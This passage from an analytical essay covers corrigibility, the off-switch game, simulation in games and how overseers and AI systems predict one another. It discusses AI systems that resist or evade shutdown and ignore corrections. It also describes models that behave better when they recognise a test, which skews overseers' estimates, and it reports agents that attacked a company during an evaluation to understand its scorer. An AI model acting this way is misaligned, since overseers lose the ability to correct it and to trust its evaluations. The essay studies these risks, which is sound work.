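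Suppose the simulated agents have the same device, so they may watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, the device starts another simulation only with probability *p*, which keeps the chain finite. An agent sees all the simulations below it but can't tell whether anyone is watching from above. Only the real agents' actions have consequences, and all the agents care only about those consequences.

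Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. An agent that has seen no defection is real with probability 1 − *p*, in which case it gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting. With probability *p* it is simulated. If it defects then, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, and the real payoff will fall from 2 to 1. Cooperating is therefore better if *p* is above one half. If the device refuses only 1% of the time, an agent that defects has a 0.99 probability of losing 1 and a 0.01 probability of gaining 1.

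Kovarik and colleagues prove that any game played with this device is strategically equivalent to the same game repeated for an uncertain number of rounds, so results about repeated games carry over. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. If *p* is high enough, any outcome can occur in equilibrium as long as each agent gets more than the others could limit it to. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one agent could demand that it defect and the other cooperate whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect for good if the other refuses. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

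Because all the players watch one simulation together, adding players doesn't multiply the number of simulations, as it does with Oesterheld's program. But cooperation fails if the chain of simulations has a fixed maximum length. If the device never runs more than three nested simulations, an agent that has seen three knows it is real and defects. An agent that has seen two knows that any agent above it will defect whatever it does, so it defects too. The same reasoning leads agents that have seen one or none to defect.

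Two copies that cooperate because they expect to choose alike rely on a disputed view of rational choice. Kovarik and colleagues trace it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted your choice and, based on that prediction, either put money in a box or left it empty. Philosophers disagree about whether your choice should count as a reason to expect the money. An agent using the simulation device doesn't need to take a position on this, because other agents may see its action and respond to it.

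The simulated agent must be unable to tell the simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy to arrange in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of numbers and returns a donation. The programs receive only the numbers, so they can't tell whether the donation is real. If the programs had access to their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks. The more an agent interacts with the world, the harder it is to put it in a simulation it can't recognise.

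### Language models told that they face themselves

Language models playing a game can seldom read or run one another, but an experimenter can tell a model who its opponent is. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) compared games in which a model was told it was playing "another AI agent" with games in which it was told it was playing itself.

The game had 20 rounds. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player, so someone who cares only about their own score and has no influence on the other player should contribute nothing. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 instead of 10. After every round, the experimenters told each model the total contribution and its own gain.

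In the first two studies, the claim that a model was playing itself was false. OpenAI's GPT-4o played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model's prompt included an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to maximise its own payoff, or only the rules. Long and Teplica ran all nine combinations of these prompts, with 100 games per combination under each description of the opponent. The two models had the same instructions in only three combinations, and neither was told what instructions the other had.

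The table shows how much a model's average contribution, in points per round, changed when the model was told it was playing against itself. It covers only games in which both models had the same kind of prompt.

| Model | Study 1, both collective | Study 1, both neutral | Study 1, both selfish | Study 2, both collective | Study 2, both neutral | Study 2, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
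| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models with the collective prompt contributed less when told they were playing themselves, and models with the selfish prompt contributed more. (One sentence in the paper says that selfish pairs contributed less, but its table and a later passage about GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 say the opposite.)

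The result for selfish models is what we would expect if they assumed that a copy would make the same choice. When both players contribute the same amount, each point they each put in raises both scores by 0.6, so a selfish model that was sure its copy would match its contribution should contribute all 10 points. This reasoning can't explain the other result. A model aiming to maximize the total should contribute everything whoever its opponent is, so learning that the opponent is a copy gives it no reason to contribute less.

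Even the selfish result has another explanation. If a player believes that each extra point it contributes will lead its opponent to contribute *m* more, that point is worth 0.8*m* − 0.2 to the player, which is positive if *m* is above 0.25. Over 20 rounds, an opponent might easily reciprocate that much. A model might just expect an opponent with a familiar name to reciprocate more, without simulating what it would do in the opponent's place.

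The second study gives more reason to doubt that the models were reasoning about copies. Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution. Most of the differences shrank to less than half a point, and several changed sign. Long and Teplica had made these changes partly because Sonnet 4's output sometimes included comments on the repeated reminders, such as a complaint in one game about the "SEVENTH reminder". Such comments were rare, but the reminders had also repeated the opponent's name. Because the study changed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered most. The models might have reasoned about copies only when asked to reason, or they might have been reacting to the wording of the first prompts.

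In a third study, each model did play with copies of itself, three at a time and all with the same kind of prompt, for 50 games in each condition. Long and Teplica conclude from all three studies that telling models they are playing themselves significantly changes how much they cooperate. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the models predict a copy's behaviour by considering what they would do themselves. Nobody asked them what they expected the other player to contribute. The comparison was also with an unnamed AI agent, so some of the effect could come from naming the opponent, whoever it was.

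A better test would use a single round, which removes reciprocity, and ask each model for a prediction as well as a choice. It would tell the model that its opponent is a copy of itself in some games and a different model in others, and state the opponent's instructions. If Sonnet 4 assumes only that a copy decides as it does, then a Sonnet 4 with selfish instructions should predict different contributions from a copy with selfish instructions and a copy with collective ones. If it predicts its own contribution in both cases, it is projecting its objective onto the copy.

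Outside an experiment, a model may also have to work out whether it is facing a copy. Long and Teplica review earlier research on this ability, which has mixed results. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. But when Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answer from a set, none did so consistently, and the models seemed to choose the answer they thought was best. A model that does this would mistake any other capable model for itself.

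A model also cannot assume that a peer with a similar writing style will make similar choices in a game. In another study from the review, seven models played a similar game for 15 rounds. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often defected, while the others mostly cooperated. A reasoning model that used its own choices to predict an ordinary chat model, even one from the same company, would probably have expected too little cooperation.

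### Shared mistakes

Agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that two models share a procedure than their overall rate of agreement. Most of the overall agreement may come from questions that both get right, and any two good models will agree on those, however differently they work. There are usually many ways to be wrong, so models that work differently are less likely to give the same wrong answer.

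Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. If they instead give the same wrong answer on 8%, they share a source of error, such as the same mistakes in their training text. Each model can then predict the other's mistakes unusually well by answering the questions itself.

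The same overlap makes the peer less useful as a check. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions in the same way, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and it is unanimous even when it is wrong. A simulator that predicts its peers by consulting its own answers will predict them correctly on those questions too. This is evidence that it can predict its peers, but not that any of them is right.

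## Predicting an overseer, and an overseer's prediction of the AI

An AI system often acts under an overseer, a person or another system that judges, permits, corrects or stops what it does. To decide whether to wait for permission, the AI has to predict what the overseer will do and why. The overseer has to predict the AI's behavior to decide how much to leave to it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever its human overseer wants, but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

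Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 4 to the human with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. If the human knows the value and decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot should therefore wait, even though the action's expected value is positive.

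Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational decision maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's decision, which depends on whether the action is good.

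Without that dependence, the robot has no reason to wait. If the human tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, less than the value of acting. The robot would then have as much reason to disable the switch as to protect itself from any other random cause of shutdown, such as lightning.

Real overseers fall somewhere in between. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth:

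0.7 × 4 × (1 − *q*) − 0.3 × 6 × *q* = 2.8 − 4.6*q*

This is more than 1.0 if *q* is below about 0.39, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. But it should tolerate fewer mistakes when it is more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is worth 4 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate below which waiting is better |
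|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | None |

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly reduces the game to the probability that the action is better than switching off and the probability that the human is rational.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the Boltzmann rule, but they define β in the opposite way, so a higher β means more random choices. With a β of 4, the human stops the good action 27% of the time and permits the bad one 18% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 1.7.

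They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value, *U*, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the two alternatives is:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how quickly that probability rises with *U*. E is the average over the robot's belief, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less sure and when the human's decisions depend more strongly on *U*. If the human decides at random, π′ is zero and waiting can only do harm.

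Sometimes a system shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can determine what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to have a good reason for pressing a big red button.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less sure of what people want. In the paper's simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

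### Attributing one's own valuation to the overseer

The last row of the table shows the effect of projection in this game. Suppose a robot is certain that the action is worth 4 and assumes that the overseer values it the same way. It expects a competent overseer to permit the action, so waiting can't be better than acting. Waiting is worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 if the overseer might make a mistake.

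A correction then has the wrong effect. Suppose the overseer errs 10% of the time and tries to stop the action. A robot that had put the probability of harm at 0.3 should raise it to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. It then expects the action to be worth about −3.9, so it stops. A robot that was already certain the action was harmless can conclude only that the overseer has made a mistake.

More corrections can make this worse if the robot also estimates the overseer's error rate. Because the robot is wrong about what the overseer wants, it counts each correction as a mistake by the overseer, which gives it more reason to ignore the next one. If it starts from one imaginary correct decision and one imaginary mistake, five corrections in a row would raise its estimate of the error rate to 6/7, or 86%.

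The robot could discover its mistake if it kept the overseer's assumed error rate fixed. At a rate of 10%, the probability of five mistaken corrections in a row is 1 in 100,000, which should lead the robot to reject its model. However, if the robot allows that the overseer might make decisions in any way at all, it can always keep its view of what the overseer wants and attribute the corrections to poor judgement, because behaviour alone doesn't determine an objective.

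Even a robot that hasn't ruled out any goal may learn only a limited amount from one instruction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this happens when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. For example, suppose a person says "stop". If they are worried about a vase, "stop" is the only sensible order, but if they want to save the battery, "slow down" would do just as well. A robot that considers the two goals equally likely, and expects the person to choose at random between equally good orders, should raise the probability that the person is worried about the vase only to two thirds, even if the person is perfectly rational.

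### Obeying orders with a wrong model of the person

The off-switch game covers one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a bad order. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's objective from the orders so far and does whatever best serves it.

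If its model of the person is right, the second robot does at least as well as the obedient robot on average. It does better if the person makes mistakes, because it eventually follows only the orders that are best for them. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong list of features, which are the properties of an action that the person might care about. In their simulations, a robot whose list left out features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose list included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would with the correct list, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

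To see why missing features reduce obedience, suppose a robot assumes that a person cares only about speed, and that each extra unit of speed is worth the same amount to them, positive or negative. The best speed must then be the highest or the lowest. If the person orders a medium speed, no objective the robot considers makes that the best choice, so the robot will never obey that order. Adding a feature for comfort, which might be highest at medium speed, would let the robot make sense of the order.

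The method of inference also matters. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, as Self Other-Modeling does, starts with no view about which objectives are likely. It will obey a person's first order if any robot that infers objectives would. It also makes the same choices if it misjudges how careless the person is, because that error only rescales the inferred objective, as in Skalse and Abate's work on inferring rewards. The same error can change the choices of the theoretically optimal robot, which starts from prior probabilities.

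Milli and colleagues used these properties to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no other orders. If its list of features is complete, a maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always find that it would have. If it finds several orders that it would have disobeyed, this suggests that features are missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than a version without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

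They advise including too many features rather than too few. Bobu and colleagues found with robot arms that a longer list also makes a missing objective harder to notice. Still, unnecessary obedience seems the less harmful error as long as the person's orders are mostly sensible.

### Errors that the system can't detect

The theorems about deferring assume that the robot has the right set of possible objectives and only needs to learn which one is true. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in that set. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is.)

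In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54.

The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person says. When θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all cases, the person loses 50. The average loss from this is 2.5, and the other cases bring in at most 1.45, so the person would be better off without the system.

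A shutdown command doesn't help if the system can choose to ignore it. The faulty system may correctly infer from the command that θ is 1, but its own formula then values the risky action at 54, so it concludes the opposite of what it should.

Carey then supposes that the system has to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works if it can, and the losses will return.

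Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. One is to give the system a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when nothing is wrong. The other is to give it, when it reaches the button, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button would lower its expected reward, but the incentive returns if avoiding the button brings any gain, such as being able to reuse its parts.

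He also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the system's model of the world treats two different actions as one. The person always orders the better action, and the system seems to predict every order correctly. It passes the test, no longer obeys orders automatically, and from then on performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the system could ignore every shutdown command and still have a perfect record of predicting them.

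Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that programmers can check thoroughly. The module should work even if the rest of the system is full of errors, and the system should have no reason to remove it. His example relies on a conveniently chosen mistake with enormous consequences, so it doesn't show how often such failures would occur. But people need an off switch mainly when something else has already gone wrong, and the theorems exclude those cases.

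### Other conditions and other designs

Later work has mostly added conditions to the original result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three: the system's uncertainty about the objective is well calibrated, the human's interventions are informative, and the system has no better way to get the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised the third. In the example above, a robot that could disable its switch, find out the action's value and then decide would get 2.8, which is more than it would get by waiting for any human who sometimes makes mistakes.

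A system may also know something its overseer doesn't, and according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that this can lead even an aligned system to resist shutdown. Suppose a robot has tested its action and knows it is worth 4, but the overseer hasn't seen the test and would stop the action as a precaution. The robot is right and both want the same thing, so they would lose 4 if the robot waited. This is a serious problem for the overseer, who can't easily distinguish such a robot from one that is merely certain it is right.

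*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds messages from the human to the robot and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. Honest messages could help the robot work out what the human wants, but they wouldn't tell the human what the robot has seen.

Another option is to stop relying on the system's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives that rank ahead of the system's task. The system compares its options on those objectives first, so no amount of confidence about the task can outweigh keeping the off switch working. This removes the calculation that led the robot to disobey when it was certain, but Carey's concern remains because a programmer could also make a mistake in the higher-ranked objectives.

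*The Veto Variable* also discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could make deference a stable habit by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. A system with this habit wouldn't need to calculate the value of deferring each time. An overseer would still have to predict whether the habit would hold in situations that training didn't cover.

### How people predict AI systems

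People often judge what someone can do from a few examples. If a colleague can solve calculus problems, we assume they can add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what happens when people extend this reasoning to language models.

In an online survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They could revise their estimate after seeing whether the model had answered a different question correctly. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it seemed likely to.

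People revised their estimates in fairly predictable ways. A small language model trained on the survey was much better at predicting which pairs would change someone's mind than a rule that looked only at whether the first answer was right. Its predictions suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. Seeing a model answer an easy question correctly has little effect on whether people expect it to answer a hard one, but seeing it get the easy question wrong makes them doubt that it can.

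Vafa and colleagues then used this model of people's expectations to test how well those expectations fitted eight language models. They scored the models for users with different attitudes to mistakes. A user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure treats a wrong answer as 99 times as important as a right one. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) when users needed to be only 50% sure, but the worst (0.379) when they needed to be 99% sure. The much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold. The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca there is small, and the result depends on simulated expectations instead of people's actual decisions to use a model.

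A stronger model can be less useful if people misjudge what it can do. In one of the paper's examples, one model can do only arithmetic. Its user works this out and asks it only arithmetic questions, so it gets everything right. Another model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, the model gets a third of them wrong.

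A smaller experiment suggests that people reason in much the same way when predicting other people, and that these predictions are better. Respondents saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles, knowing that some came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. Their confidence predicted later performance better when the answers came from a person. The experiment had only two topics and 15 people answering the questions, which is too few to estimate how large the difference is in general.

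The models in these experiments are now old, but researchers have continued to study the problem of uneven ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. People also tended to overestimate AI systems relative to themselves. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in phrasing or formatting can determine whether a system succeeds or fails. A system can therefore be right most of the time and still be hard to rely on, because its user can't tell when it will be wrong.

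People also misjudge what AI systems will choose when there is no correct answer. In the main experiment of *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 300 people made decisions about risk, delayed rewards, how to share money, and how to play games against others. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose.

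Individual predictions also varied with people's own choices. In a later experiment, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants. They projected their own choices about as much as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate. Using oneself as a model works better for predicting other people than for predicting an AI because other people are more similar to oneself. People with more experience of AI systems weren't noticeably more accurate or less inclined to project.

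The researchers expect this second pattern to outlast the first. A newer model may choose more as people expect, but people who predict its choices from their own differing preferences will make different predictions, and the model can't match them all.

Such mistakes can make an improved AI system more harmful. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the user's ideal, and a user who knows nothing about a problem has an average loss of 100 when deciding alone. An AI system always misses the ideal by 21, but the user expects it to be more like people and thinks it misses by half as much. The user therefore expects a loss of 10.5², or about 110, from delegating, and decides alone. An update then reduces the system's error to 19. The user now expects a loss of 9.5², or about 90, and delegates, but the actual loss is 19², or 361, compared with an average of 100 from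 deciding alone.

Overseers have better ways to predict a model than by analogy with themselves. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers what a model believes about a case from some of its responses, then uses those beliefs to predict its decisions. The inferred beliefs explained 60 to 90% of the variation in decisions for highly capable models, but much less for weaker ones. An overseer who measures a system's beliefs may therefore find more capable systems easier to predict, even if they are harder to predict when treated like a capable colleague.

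### An overseer from the same model family

Developers can also use one AI system to oversee another. If both come from the same model family, the overseer might try to predict the other by asking itself what it would do. The evidence on self-prediction suggests that this won't help much. One test in *Strangers to Themselves* was to predict the subjects in which a model is most likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. A ranking of subjects based on the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.37 with the model's actual behaviour, which was better than the most favourable form of self-prediction the researchers could devise. Asking models about "capable AI agents in general" also worked slightly better than asking them about themselves.

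An overseer should be able to predict an AI system better by running a copy with the same instructions and information than by questioning it. The overseer can then change one instruction at a time to find out what the behaviour depends on. This requires access to everything the original system received, and the comparison is less useful between models in the same family if they were trained differently.

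The off-switch game shows why an overseer is less useful when it is similar to the robot. Waiting was worth 2.8 because the human knew something that the robot didn't. An overseer with the same information and the same way of valuing actions as the robot would also value the action at 1.0 and always permit it. Waiting for its approval would therefore be worth only 1.0, the same as acting without it.

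An overseer that is similar but not identical to the robot falls in between. Suppose it always permits the good action, but fails to stop the bad one with probability *s* because it shares the robot's blind spot. Waiting is then worth 2.8 − 1.8*s*. If *s* is one half, this is 1.9, so the review is still useful. But people may treat it as an independent check, even though the overseer's errors tend to coincide with the robot's, as they do in majority votes among similar models. Designers can reduce *s* by giving the overseer information that the robot lacks, such as test results, or by using a different model.

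Similarity also makes the overseer easier for the system to predict, which saves time if their objectives match what people want. If they share a mistaken objective, the system will correctly predict that the overseer will approve actions that people would have stopped.

### Systems that reason about their tests

Overseers learn much of what they know about AI systems from tests, and developers and evaluators report that models sometimes reason about those tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the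 evaluation's scorer worked.

A model can reason about a grader without simulating it. The model's training data may describe similar tests, or training may have taught it which answers earn a high score. Researchers could adapt the earlier methods for detecting projection to test whether a model uses its own judgement to predict the grader's.

A system's awareness of tests matters to an overseer, whichever method produces that awareness. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The overseer will see violations in only 1% of test runs and underestimate the true rate by a factor of five. Running more tests of the same kind would make the overseer more confident in the wrong figure. To correct the estimate, the overseer needs tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use, or records of its behaviour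 in ordinary use.
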